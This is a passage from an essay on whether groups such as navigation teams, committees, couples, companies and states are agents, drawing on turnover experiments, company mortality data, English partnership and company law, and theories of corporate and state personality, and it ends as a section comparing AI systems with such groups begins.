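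Effort also matters to the question of agency. If the low-scoring groups weren't trying, the factor partly measures whether a group had adopted the experimenters' goals, but if they were trying, it measures only competence. In either case, a group's general ability could come from how its members treat one another, without the group being an additional agent. A couple who listen to each other may be good at planning holidays, repairing bicycles and helping with homework, but this is little evidence that the couple has goals beyond those of the two people.

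### Steering a ship by a calculation that nobody does alone

In most of these experiments, one person could in principle have done the whole task. The anthropologist Edwin Hutchins studied a team whose members each did only part of a calculation. *Cognition in the Wild* (1995) describes how the navigators of a US Navy ship, which he calls the *Palau*, brought it in and out of harbour.

Near land, the team worked out the ship's position every few minutes. A sailor on each side of the bridge pointed a telescopic sight at a landmark, such as a lighthouse, and read off its bearing, the angle between north and the landmark. The sailors telephoned the bearings to a recorder, who logged them. A plotter drew a line on the chart from each landmark along its bearing. The ship was where the lines crossed, or inside the small triangle that three lines formed if the readings were slightly off. The plotter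 marked where the ship should be a few minutes later, and the team chose landmarks for the next reading.

Hutchins argued that the team could do all this in the right order without anyone having a plan of the whole in mind. The sailor at the telescope waited for the recorder's signal, read the bearing and reported it. He didn't need to know how the plotter would draw the line. The recorder watched the clock and wrote down what came over the telephone. Each person needed to know only what to do in particular situations, and one person's action usually prompted the next.

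So far the team resembles the film extras with their cards of instructions, and might be no more of an agent than they are. But the routine broke down once, when the *Palau* lost power while entering harbour and its gyrocompass failed. The sailors could then measure only the angle between a landmark and the ship's bow. To get the landmark's bearing from true north, someone had to add to that angle the ship's heading on the magnetic compass, a correction for the ship's own magnetism, and another for the difference between magnetic and true north. If the heading was 310 degrees, the corrections were 2 and 14, and the landmark was 50 degrees to the right of the bow, the sum was 376, which gives a bearing of 16 degrees after subtracting a full circle of 360.

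The plotter and the recorder had to do this sum for every landmark while the ship was moving. They made mistakes, added the numbers in different orders, and passed parts of the sum back and forth. About halfway through the 66 lines the team drew, the two men settled into an efficient division of labour. According to Hutchins, neither had designed it. It emerged as each man adjusted to what the other was giving him.

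The team was situationally robust because it kept its goal and found new means, and it did this without a meeting or a vote. This is better evidence for goal-directedness than a high score in a game, because the change in conditions was real and the old routine no longer worked. Hutchins's case also shows that a group can have a representation that no member produced alone. The ship's officers could use the position on the chart to guide the ship without repeating the calculation.

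Neither point requires a group agent in addition to the sailors. The plotter could see the whole chart, and he and the recorder both knew the ship needed a position, so Bratman could explain their persistence by their linked intentions. The navy had also given them the task and could command them to continue. Neither man had planned the order in which they ended up adding the numbers, so their intentions don't explain it, but that order was a means to something both already wanted.

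## Whether a group's goals outlast its members

The plotter and the recorder on the *Palau* would in time have left for other posts, and two more sailors would have taken their places. The ship would still have been the *Palau*, and its navigators would still have wanted to know where it was. But unless someone had taught the newcomers the quick way of adding up the bearings, they would have had to find one for themselves the next time the gyrocompass failed. When we ask whether a group persists, we may have any of four things in mind:

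- Its identity: it is still the same group.
- Its goal: it is still trying to bring about the same thing.
- Its know-how: its members can still do what earlier members could do, and know who does what.
- Its ability to replace members: it can take in newcomers and carry on.

### Quartets, couples and committees

Whether a group survives a change of members is a separate question from whether its goals do. A university's library committee might have three members, one of whom is replaced every summer. After three summers all its members are new, but it is still the same committee. A couple can't replace a member and remain the same couple, though its goals may survive. A widow who remarries may go on paying off the house that she and her first husband meant to own.

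String quartets vary in whether they outlast their members. The Juilliard String Quartet, which began in 1946, has replaced all its founders and still performs under the same name. The Amadeus Quartet stopped in 1987 when its viola player died, after almost forty years with the same four players. Many other violists could have played the part, but the remaining three players didn't want to continue without him. So whether a group can replace a member depends partly on what its members would accept, which can differ even between groups of the same size and kind.

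A goal can also disappear while the group continues. The American charity now called March of Dimes began in 1938 as a campaign against polio. After vaccines had largely brought the disease under control, the charity kept its volunteers and fundraising skill and began working on birth defects. A goal can outlast the group, too, as when a hiring committee disbands without finding anyone and the department sets up another to fill the same post. Divorced parents who go on speaking two languages to their children have likewise kept a goal they formed as a couple.

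### Replacing people one at a time

In 1961, Robert Jacobs and Donald Campbell tested whether a group would keep an arbitrary belief after everyone who introduced it had left. They used an illusion in which a small, stationary light seems to move in a dark room. People's estimates of how far it moves depend heavily on what others in the room say. People left to themselves usually said about 4 inches. In one version of the experiment, three of the four people in the room were secretly helping the experimenters and said 15 or 16 inches. After each round, or "generation", a new participant replaced one helper, so by the fourth generation all the helpers had gone. The experimenters then replaced the earlier participants one at a time.

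The estimates fell sharply towards the usual level in every version that used helpers, and starting with more helpers made little clear difference. But according to Baum, Richerson and colleagues (2004), in *Cultural evolution in laboratory microsocieties including traditions of rule giving*, the exaggeration that the helpers had planted lasted for several replacements after the last helper left.

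MacNeil and Sherif (1976), in *Norm change over subject generations as a function of arbitrariness*, suspected that Jacobs and Campbell's helpers weren't very credible, because they always said 15 or 16 inches when estimates normally vary by several inches. They repeated the experiment with helpers whose estimates varied more, either from 9 to 15 inches or from 15 to 21. The table gives the share of all estimates that fell within the helpers' range in the generations after the last helper left.

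| Generation without helpers | Helpers had said 9–15 inches | Helpers had said 15–21 inches |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 91% | 63% |
| 2nd | 83% | 28% |
| 4th | 72% | 5% |
| 6th | 37% | 1% |
| 8th | 27% | 2% |

By the fourth of these generations, nobody in the room had ever heard a helper speak. In the groups that started with the milder exaggeration, almost three quarters of the estimates were still in the helpers' range, so the participants must have passed it on to one another. The wilder exaggeration had nearly gone by then, and the average estimate had fallen from about 16 inches to 8. Jacobs and Campbell's explanation was that each newcomer guesses a little lower than the people already there, then influences the next newcomer. MacNeil and Sherif ran only two groups of each kind, so the exact percentages could easily have been different, but the gap between the two columns is large.

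The belief about the light was not a goal, and the participants had no reason to care about it. A 1971 follow-up by Karl Weick and David Gilfillan came closer to testing a goal because it gave groups something to achieve. Three men each had to name a number from 0 to 10, without talking, so that the three numbers added up to a target. Two of them could, for instance, always say 5 and leave the third to make up the difference. At least 25 procedures would have worked, and the experimenters assigned each group either an easy one or a complicated one. They then replaced the men one by one for 11 generations. Groups given an easy procedure kept it to the end, even though others were just as easy, while groups given a complicated one had switched to something simpler by the fourth generation.

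According to MacNeil and Sherif, the experimenters told each newcomer the official procedure, so the groups that switched did so despite their instructions. These groups changed only their means and kept their goal. But the experimenters also gave each group its target, so newcomers didn't have to learn the goal from existing members.

### What newcomers have to learn

Baum and colleagues studied groups of four students who chose together between two kinds of word puzzle. Solving a red puzzle earned each student 10 cents. Solving a blue one earned each student 25 cents, but the group then had to wait before starting another. Either kind took about a minute to solve, so red paid about 10 cents a minute. If the wait was three minutes, blue paid 25 cents every four minutes, or about 6 cents a minute. Blue still looked better to anyone who thought only about the next puzzle. Every 12 minutes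 a new student replaced the longest-serving one, for 10 to 15 generations.

With the three-minute wait, all six groups strongly preferred red by the fourth generation. Older members explained to newcomers how to choose, although some of their explanations were wrong. With a two-minute wait, the difference in pay was smaller and harder to notice, and two of the six groups later shifted strongly towards blue. These groups had a goal and an accepted way of deciding, and some kept a sensible policy as their members changed. But every new student already wanted to earn money, so the groups had to pass on only their know-how.

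Know-how can even improve while members change. *Human Teaching and Cumulative Cultural Evolution* describes experiments by Christine Caldwell and Ailsa Millen in which people made paper aeroplanes or built towers from spaghetti and modelling clay. The planes flew farther and the towers got taller as the experimenters replaced people one after another, even though a different person made each attempt and nobody had more time than anyone else.

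Turnover hurts a team, however, when the team's skill depends on who is in it. In the 1990s, Richard Moreland, Linda Argote and colleagues taught people to assemble radios. Groups whose members had trained together later did better than groups whose members had trained alone, partly because they knew who was good at which part. When the researchers trained people in groups and then mixed the groups up, most of this advantage disappeared. People still knew how to build a radio, but they didn't know their new teammates' strengths. In another experiment, Argote and colleagues had groups of three fold paper. Groups that kept losing a member made less than groups that stayed together, and the gap widened over time. A climbing team that replaces one person may also do worse, even if the newcomer is a better climber.

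Organisations reduce this loss by attaching knowledge to routines and posts. Levitt and March (1988) describe organisations as learning from experience by changing their routines and judging the results against their targets. A routine can outlast the people who devised it, such as when a bakery still rests its dough overnight after the baker who discovered the benefit has retired. *The Role of Institutionalization in Cultural Persistence* (Zucker, 1977) reports an experiment in which shared understandings were more uniform, lasted longer and resisted change better in more institutionalised settings. Zucker (1987) later explained that the term covers patterns of action that people treat as rules and that belong to formal structures rather than to particular people. On the *Palau*, for example, whoever serves as recorder writes down the bearings because the post requires it.

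A small group can use records and formal roles to preserve its goals when members leave. A three-person library committee, for example, can keep minutes and have a chair. But couples rarely write anything down, and one partner may be the only one who knows how the boiler works.

### How a goal reaches the next members

A group's goal can survive turnover in at least three ways. Newcomers may already share it, as when people join a choir because they like singing. They may adopt it from other members, as when someone joins a mountain rescue team to make friends and comes to care about rescuing people. Or they may do a job that serves the goal without sharing it, like a driver who delivers flour to a bakery chain.

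If newcomers always arrive with the goal, its survival is weak evidence of a group agent because, as with a well-kept village footpath, each person's own wish explains what that person does. The evidence is stronger when an earlier decision still guides people who didn't take part in it. Suppose the library committee votes to stop buying printed journals. Four years later, everyone who voted has left the committee, and one of the new members loves printed journals. If the committee still turns down a request for a printed journal, and would keep doing so until it voted again, its goal has outlasted both the original members and their opinions. This is a harder test of internal robustness, because replacing all the members can change every private wish at once.

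How newcomers learn also affects what survives. In a transmission chain, each person learns from one predecessor and passes the information to one successor, as in the game of telephone. Mesoudi and Whiten (2008), in *The multiple roles of cultural transmission experiments in understanding human cultural evolution*, report that stories passed along such chains become shorter and lose detail until little more than the gist remains. In replacement groups, a newcomer can usually learn from several experienced people at once and influence them in return, as *Experimental assessment of capacities for cumulative culture* explains. A three-person committee that replaces one member a year has two people left to correct the newcomer's mistakes, while a family business that passes from a widowed father to his only daughter has nobody to do this.

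Passing information along a chain of people may also change it. In *Norms emerge through iterated learning*, researchers gave people stories about imaginary creatures, including yellow ones for whom purple berries were poisonous, and passed the retellings along chains of four generations. Some retellings turned a fact about danger into a rule about what the creatures ought to do. The library committee might similarly forget that it stopped buying journals to save money and go on refusing them when someone offers to pay, in which case its rule would have survived but perhaps not its original goal.

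### How long companies and marriages last

Many listed companies are short-lived, although people often assume that firms outlast families. In *The mortality of companies*, Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues (2015) studied more than 25,000 companies listed on North American stock markets between 1950 and 2009. They found a typical half-life of about ten years in every business sector, meaning that half of newly listed companies were gone about a decade later. Old companies were about as likely to disappear in the next year as young ones. If that holds at every age, a quarter of companies last twenty years and about one in 32 lasts fifty.

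Marriages last longer than this. The US National Center for Health Statistics estimated from surveys between 2006 and 2010 that 68 percent of American women's first marriages would last at least ten years without separation or divorce, and that 52 percent would last at least twenty. Unlike companies, marriages also seem less likely to end the longer they have lasted. About a third end in the first ten years, but only about a quarter of those that remain end in the next ten. The more familiar figure of about twelve years, from England and Wales, is the typical length of only those marriages that end in divorce, so it makes marriages look shorter than they are.

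The comparison is rough because a listed company has usually existed for some years before it joins the stock market, and it can leave the records because another company has bought it. If a rival bought the bakery chain, the same people might go on baking the same bread in the same shops. Most firms are never listed, and many of these are short-lived. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, about half of new American businesses close within five years. *On the Mortality of Companies*, a 2022 paper, also finds that companies have become more likely to die early, and extends the trend in its data to a maximum lifetime of 283 years, assuming no mergers or takeovers. That limit is unreliable, since the Japanese temple builder Kongō Gumi, which by tradition dates from 578, remained a family business until another company took it over in 2006. When the family had no suitable son, it could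 adopt a son-in-law as the next head.

None of these figures measures a group's capacity to survive turnover. A company that replaces its whole board twice and closes after eight years has survived more turnover than a marriage that lasts sixty years. The company's advantage is that it can continue when someone leaves, and this matters more as a group grows. Suppose each member of a group independently has a 90 percent chance of staying for another year, and the group ends when anyone leaves. A pair then has about a 12 percent chance of lasting ten years (0.9²⁰), and a quartet has about a 1.5 percent chance (0.9⁴⁰). A company of four thousand would almost certainly end within a week.

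### Groups that keep themselves going

A 2022 theory makes self-maintenance central to agency. Lewis-Martin (2022), in *What kinds of groups are group agents?*, argues that an agent must first be an individual, distinct from its surroundings, and that it becomes one by keeping itself going. He calls this the autonomous individuation account. It has two conditions:

- Operational closure: the processes that make up the system sustain one another. If A sustains B, B sustains C, and C sustains A, the three form a closed system.
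- Precariousness: each process would stop or run down without the support of the others.

A plant meets both conditions, since its roots, stem and leaves keep one another alive. It also needs the sun, but the sun isn't part of it, because the plant does nothing to sustain the sun. Lewis-Martin thinks a university works the same way. Lecturers can't teach without students, students can't enrol without administrators, and nobody gets paid for long if the teaching stops. People can come and go as long as someone does each job. He also counts machines as parts of a system if they do some of its jobs, as self-service checkouts do in a shop.

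Lewis-Martin calls such systems proper groups. He classes reading groups, groups of friends and romantic couples as mere collectives, in which people only share intentions and what the group does depends on its members' attitudes. He also discusses Tuomela's example of John and Jane, who intend to paint their house together. If John hurts his back, Jane can go on painting, so her activity doesn't depend on his and the two aren't a proper group. If they started a house-painting company in which John found the customers and Jane did the painting, she would soon run out of work without him, and he would have nothing to sell without her. The company may then be a proper group, and either of them could hire a replacement for the other.

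Lewis-Martin's test sorts groups less neatly than his examples suggest. Suppose two parents with a baby work opposite shifts, one during the day and the other at night. Each can go to work only because the other is at home, and they need both wages to pay the rent on the home where they look after the baby. If either parent stops doing their part, the whole arrangement soon fails. By this test, they seem to be as closed and precarious as John and Jane's company. He could reply that he meant couples held together only by wanting each other's company, but then some couples would be proper groups and others mere collectives.

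The test also admits a group that Pettit excludes. Lewis-Martin counts bathers who form a chain to save a swimmer as a group agent, because each person's grip depends on everyone else's and the chain breaks if someone in the middle lets go. He still counts them even though they go home afterwards, since agents last for different lengths of time. He is right about that, but the grips only keep the chain together. They don't represent the swimmer or determine what to do if she drifts away, which each bather must judge individually. Lewis-Martin doesn't think that agents need beliefs or desires, and he regards self-maintenance as only one condition of agency, alongside acting on the environment and having goals or norms. Someone who accepts List's definition will want to know which of the chain's states are representations.

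Keeping a group going can also conflict with its goal. A hiring committee could keep meeting by rejecting every good applicant, but it would then fail at hiring. A committee that hires well is no longer needed once it has filled the post. So self-maintenance may help explain why the March of Dimes survived the defeat of polio, but we can't use it to identify a group's goal.

### Fifty-year plans

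List and Pettit hold that group agents must be able to survive changes in membership, which seems to rule out couples. But an agent doesn't need replaceable parts. A person is an agent, even though nobody can replace a person's whole brain and have the same person afterwards. The kitchen robot would still clear the floor even if its processor couldn't be exchanged without making it a different robot. That a spouse can't be replaced may show that a couple isn't a group in List and Pettit's sense, but it doesn't show that the couple isn't an agent. An agent needs to keep pursuing its goal through the changes it survives. A couple can do this if one partner loses a job, or loses interest in the house for a while but keeps paying anyway.

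The taxi party from the bus stop needed to last only until it reached the next town. Some goals take much longer, and a group can reach them only if it lasts long enough. A couple in their seventies can plant an oak wood and sincerely want it to stand there in a hundred and fifty years. While they live, they can pursue this goal by choosing the site well and keeping the deer out. After that, someone else has to look after the trees. If they leave the wood to a charity with trustees who choose their own successors, their goal may outlive them, but the charity will then be the one pursuing it.

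Even a charity that lasts that long may lose its goal. If it has three trustees and replaces one every year, fifty people will have joined it after fifty years. Each might care slightly less about oaks than the trustees who explained the job, just as each newcomer in the dark room guessed slightly lower. A written statement of purpose would help, because every trustee could read the original instead of relying on the last person's version. But Weick and Gilfillan's players dropped a complicated procedure even though the experimenters explained it to every newcomer, so the trustees may also need a reason to follow the document, such as a neighbour who complains when they neglect the wood.

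For goals of ordinary length, the ability to replace members may matter less than how likely the group is to stay together. Based on American figures, a couple who marry and take out a twenty-year mortgage have a roughly even chance of still being together when they pay it off. A newly listed company with a twenty-year plan has about a one-in-four chance of still being listed when the plan ends.

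## What legal standing gives to firms and states

When a director of the bakery chain retires, nobody has to work out which ovens were hers, because they all belong to the chain. The chain is a legal person, meaning an entity that the law allows to own property, make contracts, sue and be sued in its own name. States are legal persons too, while hiring committees and climbing teams are not. But two people can gain legal standing while carrying on with the same work, so legal standing does not by itself separate large organisations from small groups. Comparing the two people before and after they gain it shows what it changes.

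### Two friends and an oven

Suppose the chain began in England with two friends, Priya and Sam. They bought an oven together and baked bread for their neighbours on Saturdays, charging only what the flour cost. After a year they started to make a profit, and some years later they registered a company. The table gives the usual legal position at each stage.

| | Baking for neighbours | Partnership | Company |
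|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns the oven? | Priya and Sam, half each | Priya and Sam, who must use it for the business | The company |
| Whom does the lease bind? | Whoever signed it | Both, even if only one signed for the business | The company |
| Whom does a customer sue? | Whoever sold the bread | Either partner or both | The company |
| What can Sam's private creditor take? | Sam's half of the oven | Sam's share of the profits, but not the oven | Sam's shares |
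| What happens if Sam dies? | His heirs get half the oven | The partnership ends | His heirs get his shares, and the company continues |

In the first year, Sam's personal debts could have ended the baking. If he had failed to pay a credit card bill, court officers might have sold the oven and given Priya half the price, leaving the two of them with nothing to bake in.

Priya and Sam didn't have to sign anything to become partners. Under the *Partnership Act 1890*, people are partners if they carry on a business in common with a view to profit, even if they have never heard of the Act. Owning an oven together is not enough. Once they are partners, each can take on obligations that bind the other. If Sam takes a short lease on a shop in the ordinary course of business, Priya owes the rent too. If a customer breaks a tooth on a stone in a loaf, the customer can recover the whole cost from either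 of them. Partnership also stops Sam's private creditors from seizing the oven. They have to ask a court for a charge on his share of the business, and Priya can then pay it off or dissolve the partnership.

The Act also gives partners a decision procedure if they haven't agreed on one. A majority settles ordinary matters, but changing the nature of the business takes everyone's consent. Priya and Sam are the only two partners, so a majority means both of them, and they need each other's agreement for both kinds of decision.

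The law even has a rule about what a firm knows. If a supplier warns Sam that a batch of flour is contaminated, the law treats the firm as having been notified, whether or not he tells Priya. This rule helps settle who is responsible for the bread, but it doesn't determine what information guides the baking. If Priya hears nothing and goes on using the flour, the bakery doesn't know about the contamination in the sense that matters for agency, just as the hiring committee didn't know what Ada hadn't mentioned.

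If one of three partners dies, the other two can carry on under an agreement made in advance. Sam's death leaves only Priya, and one person can't be a partnership. She could go on baking alone, but she would owe Sam's heirs the value of his share and might have to sell the oven to pay them.

Registering a company removes this problem. According to the official notes to the *Companies Act 2006*, a registered company is a legal person distinct from its owners and managers. Priya and Sam transfer the oven to the company and hold shares instead. A creditor who takes Sam's shares gets his vote and his part of any dividends, but can't seize the oven. If Sam dies and his daughter inherits the shares, the company keeps its lease, debts and oven.

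This last feature, which lawyers call perpetual succession, means that the legal person stays the same through any change in its members. The phrase appears in the Irish Statute Book's *Companies (Consolidation) Act, 1908*, under which the first members and anyone who later joined them formed a single body. Perpetual succession allows a company to outlive its founders but does not prevent it from failing while they are still young.

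Limited liability means that the owners of a company can lose what they put into it, but its creditors can't take the owners' homes and savings to pay its debts. For a business as small as this one, the protection is often incomplete. A landlord may refuse to lease a shop to the company unless Priya and Sam personally guarantee the rent. If Sam carelessly let the stone get into the dough, the customer may be able to sue him as well as the company.

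### Keeping the owners' creditors away from the oven

In *The Essential Role of Organizational Law*, the legal scholars Hansmann and Kraakman (2000) argue that the essential function of organisational law is to protect a firm's assets from its owners' personal creditors. They consider limited liability, the best-known advantage of a company, secondary. In a later article with Richard Squire, *Law and the Rise of the Firm*, they call this protection of the firm's assets entity shielding, and hold that it has mattered more than limited liability both economically and historically.

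Suppose the bakery's equipment is worth £30,000 and it owes a miller £20,000. Sam privately owes £25,000, and neither friend owns anything a creditor could take apart from his half of the bakery. Without shielding, Sam's private creditor could take half the equipment, worth £15,000, before the miller is paid. That would leave £15,000 for the miller, who would lose £5,000 because of Sam's private debt. With shielding, the miller has first claim on the equipment and gets the full £20,000. Sam's creditor can then take at most £5,000, Sam's half of what remains.

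A miller with this protection needs to check only whether the bakery is financially sound. Without it, he would also have to check Priya's and Sam's private debts and any other business either had a stake in, because if one of those businesses failed, its creditors might come after the oven. Nobody could keep track of this for a firm with thousands of shareholders who trade every day. Hansmann and Kraakman accept that the owners of a small partnership with stable membership can reasonably monitor one another's finances.

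They also argue that people could arrange limited liability without a special law. Priya and Sam could write into each contract that the supplier may claim only against the bakery's property. But to protect the oven from their private creditors by contract, they would have to persuade every such creditor they ever had, from the mortgage lender to the dentist, to let the miller be paid first from the bakery's property. The miller would then have to trust that they had asked everyone.

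This theory has more support among scholars of business law than any other, according to *Organizational Law as Commitment Device* (2017), which questions it. Hansmann and Kraakman also mention that people who simply own something together may be unable to use a contract to permanently give up their right to divide it. Shareholders, by contrast, generally can't withdraw their share of a company's property unless enough of them vote to close the company. This restricts the owners as well as their creditors.

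Both protections are a source of internal robustness for a group with a long-term goal. The bakery can go on making bread when a member goes bankrupt, loses interest or dies. The law makes the bakery less likely to lose the means of making bread because of events in its members' private lives, though it doesn't give the bakery that goal.

### From the city council to the company

Universities and monasteries were corporations centuries before businesses were. In the thirteenth century, church lawyers came to treat such a body as a single imagined person. Pope Innocent IV forbade bishops to excommunicate an entire corporation, because innocent members would suffer with the guilty.

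The jurist Baldus de Ubaldis, who taught at Perugia in the fourteenth century, applied the idea to cities. In Roman law the emperor was lord of the world, yet Italian cities were making laws and treaties as if nobody stood above them. Baldus's teacher Bartolus had argued that such a city was its own emperor. Baldus distinguished the people of a city from the individual men living there, and treated the people as one person, able to deliberate and decide through its council. On this view, if the councillors borrowed money for a bridge, the city owed it, and still owed it after they had all left office.

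Lawyers treated Baldus's city as one debtor. The city also had a council that could gather information, settle disputes and change its plans. The city's legal status and its council's abilities are easy to confuse, and later theories tend to start from one or the other.

Chesterman (2026) describes the main theories of corporate personality in the chapter *From Slaves to Synths*. Under the fiction theory, a version of which Hobbes held, a corporation is a person only because the law treats it as one. Under the closely related concession theory, it is also the state that grants this status and can withhold it. In 1819 the US Supreme Court called a corporation "an artificial being, invisible, intangible, and existing only in contemplation of law". Under the aggregate theory, "corporation" is shorthand for agreements among individual people, a view similar to Jensen and Meckling's.

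The realist theory holds that an organised group has its own interests and identity, which the law recognises rather than creates. Its best-known defender was the German legal historian Otto von Gierke, who thought that medieval guilds and towns had a real common will. Chesterman notes that realism appeals more to theorists and sociologists than to judges and legislators, and that in practice the state decides who gets recognition. He also quotes the philosopher John Dewey, who observed in 1926 that courts decide cases without agreeing on a theory of legal personality, and sometimes without having one.

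The fiction theory describes legal standing well, because a rule creates that standing and the legislature can end it by repealing the rule. Gierke was describing how the members of a guild decide what to do and then do it, which they could continue to do after a repeal. If legal standing and group agency are separate, each should sometimes exist without the other.

### Companies with nothing inside

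A shell company is a registered company with no staff or business of its own. Suppose Sam sets up Northgate Holdings to own a flat, with himself as the only shareholder and director. The company can sue a tenant who doesn't pay. But it has no beliefs or aims about the flat apart from Sam's, and when he changes his mind, nothing in the company stops him.

A company is easy to create. The amended text of the Companies Act, *Part 2 Company formation* (2010), allows one person to form a company for any lawful purpose. The Act's rules on *Registration and its effect* make the certificate conclusive evidence that the company is duly registered, but the certificate is not evidence that anyone in the company makes decisions as a group.

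English law has long accepted companies that are in effect one person's business. Aron Salomon, a bootmaker, held 20,001 of his company's 20,007 shares, and his wife and children held the other six. When the company failed, its liquidator wanted Salomon to pay its debts. The House of Lords decided in 1896 that he didn't have to, because the company was legally a separate person, even though its goals hardly differed from his.

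Large firms show the same gap between legal standing and agency. Hansmann and Kraakman imagine a business that runs hotels and oil fields. It could be one company with two divisions, or a parent company that owns a hotel company and an oil company. The same board controls everything in either case, so the same agent seems to be making the decisions. But the first structure has one legal person and the second has three. The owners might choose the second structure so that a linen supplier, who understands hotels, needn't worry about the price of oil.

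A shell company can acquire goals. If Sam brought in two more directors, and all three voted on what to buy and followed the result even when he preferred something else, Northgate might become a group agent without any change to its certificate.

### Clubs, couples and pirates

Many clubs in England are unincorporated, meaning their members have never registered a company or obtained a charter. One such club might be a choir that has sung every week for sixty years. It has written rules, an elected committee and a savings account for a new piano, and all its founders are dead. The choir can't own the piano in its name, so three members will hold it as trustees. On every test of agency so far, it does better than Northgate Holdings and about as well as many small companies.

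Two groups can differ in legal standing only because they are on different sides of a border. The Partnership Act 1890 makes a partnership a legal person in Scotland but not in England. If Priya and Sam had set up in Dumfries instead of Carlisle, their partnership would have been a legal person from the start, even though they would have baked the same bread and argued about the same things.

The legal standing of married couples varies in the same way. When Hansmann and Kraakman compared American states in 2000, they found that Wisconsin and Arizona reserved a couple's shared property for the creditors of the marriage, and concluded that marriage was a legal entity there. In California, a creditor of only one spouse could claim against all the marital property. This gave the couple less protection than two unmarried people who owned a house together, so they suggested calling marriage in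 California an "anti-entity". A couple who moved from Milwaukee to Los Angeles while saving for a house would have lost most of their legal standing, but presumably would still have wanted the house.

Criminal gangs are a harder test, because the law deliberately denies them standing. Nobody may form a company for an unlawful purpose, and a partnership dissolves as soon as its business becomes illegal. Yet a smuggling gang can plan for months, replace arrested members, and change its route when a port becomes too dangerous. In the 1720s the crew of the pirate Bartholomew Roberts sailed under written articles that gave each man a vote in important matters and fixed his share of the plunder. No court would have enforced these articles, so the crew had to rely on the members' interest in their shares and on penalties they imposed on one another, including marooning.

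Such penalties work less well on outsiders. Hansmann and Kraakman say that people can back a promise with personal or reputational sanctions instead of property, but call these poor substitutes, particularly when a firm has many owners who change over time. A gang can threaten a supplier who cheats it, but a supplier whom the gang cheats can't sue, so he will probably want cash. The choir has a milder version of this problem, since a bank may want a choir member to sign for a loan.

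### What standing changes

Legal standing is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for being a group agent, and it is only weak evidence that a group has goals. It's still a useful clue in practice, because people often register a company when they have a business to run. But how a company makes decisions is better evidence of whether it is an agent than its registration is.

Legal standing does affect what an existing agent can do. Priya and Sam's partnership could already set a goal and revise its plans. As a company, it can also borrow from strangers, sign a lease that will outlast either of them, and survive Sam's bankruptcy. These advantages matter most for goals that are expensive, take decades, or depend on people who don't know one another. A climbing team that will be home in three weeks would gain almost nothing from them, and two parents who trust each other can manage without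 most of them for a long time.

Legal standing can also help create an agent. Under company law, someone is expected to have authority to make contracts, and firms usually get a board that meets, keeps minutes and answers for its decisions. Two friends who had never settled anything properly might start to do so because they have to name directors on a registration form, or they might fill it in and carry on as before.

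List and Pettit would have legal standing follow from agency, rather than the reverse. Briggs (2012) explains in *The Normative Standing of Group Agents* that they argue we morally ought to grant group agents legal rights and responsibilities, though more limited rights than individual people have. Briggs thinks the philosophy of mind supports their view that groups are fit to bear these rights and responsibilities, but raises objections about the value of granting them. Whether a group is fit to bear rights is a separate question from whether granting them is worthwhile. The choir, for example, could bear the rights of a company, but its members may prefer not to file accounts every year.

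### What a state adds

Companies get their legal standing from states, but no higher authority registers a state or compels it to pay its debts. States also differ from companies in how they gain members and hold them to decisions.

Most people are born into a state, just as they are born into a family. A grown child can usually move out, but a citizen who wants to leave has to find another country that will take her. A state therefore has a steady supply of new members and loses relatively few. New members don't start out with any of the state's goals, so it has to rely on schools, laws and habit to get them to act in keeping with those goals.

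In a 1919 lecture, the sociologist Max Weber defined the state as the human community that successfully claims a monopoly of legitimate physical force within a territory. Force gives a state an internal robustness that few other groups have. A member of the hiring committee who stops caring about the appointment can stay away, but a taxpayer who opposes a war still helps to pay for it, because otherwise the state will fine her or send her to prison. The territory adds to this robustness because it determines who has to obey, whether or not they have agreed to.

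But a state can use force only if somebody is willing to carry it out. On 9 October 1989, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig against the East German government. The security forces had prepared to stop them but let them pass. The government resigned within a month. A state can compel most of its members only while enough of the others cooperate without being compelled, and in this respect it depends on its members much as a committee does.

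The usual legal test for a state comes from the Montevideo Convention of 1933, a treaty among American states. It gives four criteria:

- a permanent population;
- a defined territory;
- a government;
- the capacity to enter into relations with other states.

Population and territory have no parallel in the definition of a goal-directed agent. Government comes close to a decision procedure, and the capacity for foreign relations resembles Pettit's capacity for commitment, so half of the test for statehood is roughly a test of whether there is a group agent that others can deal with.

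Under the Convention, a state exists politically whether or not other states recognise it, a view lawyers call the declaratory theory. On the rival constitutive theory, recognition is part of what makes something a state. The dispute parallels the one between realists and fiction theorists, and real cases again show that standing and agency don't always go together. Taiwan has a population, a territory, an elected government and an army, but few other states formally recognise it. Somalia remained a member of the United Nations throughout the 1990s, although it had no working central government after January 1991. Taiwan resembles the choir, while Somalia in those years was a little like Northgate Holdings, though it had nobody directing it as Sam directs Northgate.

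### Wendt's case that states are persons

Scholars of international relations regularly explain events by what states believe and want, though many would call this only a convenient way of speaking. The political scientist Alexander Wendt disagreed in *The State as Person in International Theory* (2004), arguing that these explanations work too well for the states in them to be mere fictions. If we can predict that one state will arm because it fears another, and our predictions are much worse when we leave out the fear, we have reason to believe the state has such attitudes. Scientists believe in things they can't see for the same kind of reason.

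Wendt considered three senses in which a state might be a person. It might be an intentional system, with beliefs and desires that guide its actions, it might be something like an organism, or it might be conscious. He was most confident about states being intentional systems and most tentative about their being conscious. In an earlier book he had required a state to have a structure through which its members authorise joint decisions and carry them out regularly, which is close to what French required of companies.

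Colin Wight replied in *State Agency* (2004) that only human beings act. He saw the state as a structure of offices and rules that gives some people powers they would otherwise lack and limits how they can use them. A minister's office allows her to close a border, but she still makes the decision. Wight worried that describing the state as a person would obscure her role and the question of who was responsible.

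He was right that nothing happens in a state unless people do it, but the same is true of a committee of three, and List's definition allows a group to act through its people. A different weakness in Wendt's argument is that the predictions may not work well enough to support it. Treating the United States as one chooser in the Cuban missile crisis, for instance, leaves out the disagreements among officials that Allison used to explain the blockade. Wendt's inference may hold for a state that has settled its policy but fail for the same state earlier, while its ministers are still arguing.

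The inference also doesn't depend on most of the things that set states apart, such as births, borders, prisons or a seat at the United Nations. It requires people who accept a way of making decisions and keep to the results, and an observer who predicts their behavior better by treating them as a single agent. Wendt applied it to states because his subject was world politics, but it could also apply to a hiring committee.

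## Which groups make good comparisons for AI systems

People who write about advanced AI often compare it with companies, and sometimes with states. People set up both, and both may later pursue goals their founders wouldn't recognise. But different worries about AI call for different comparisons. A company may be a fair model of a system that is hard to shut down, but a poor model of three AI programs that share a task, which may have more in common with a hiring committee.

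### Companies as artificial creatures

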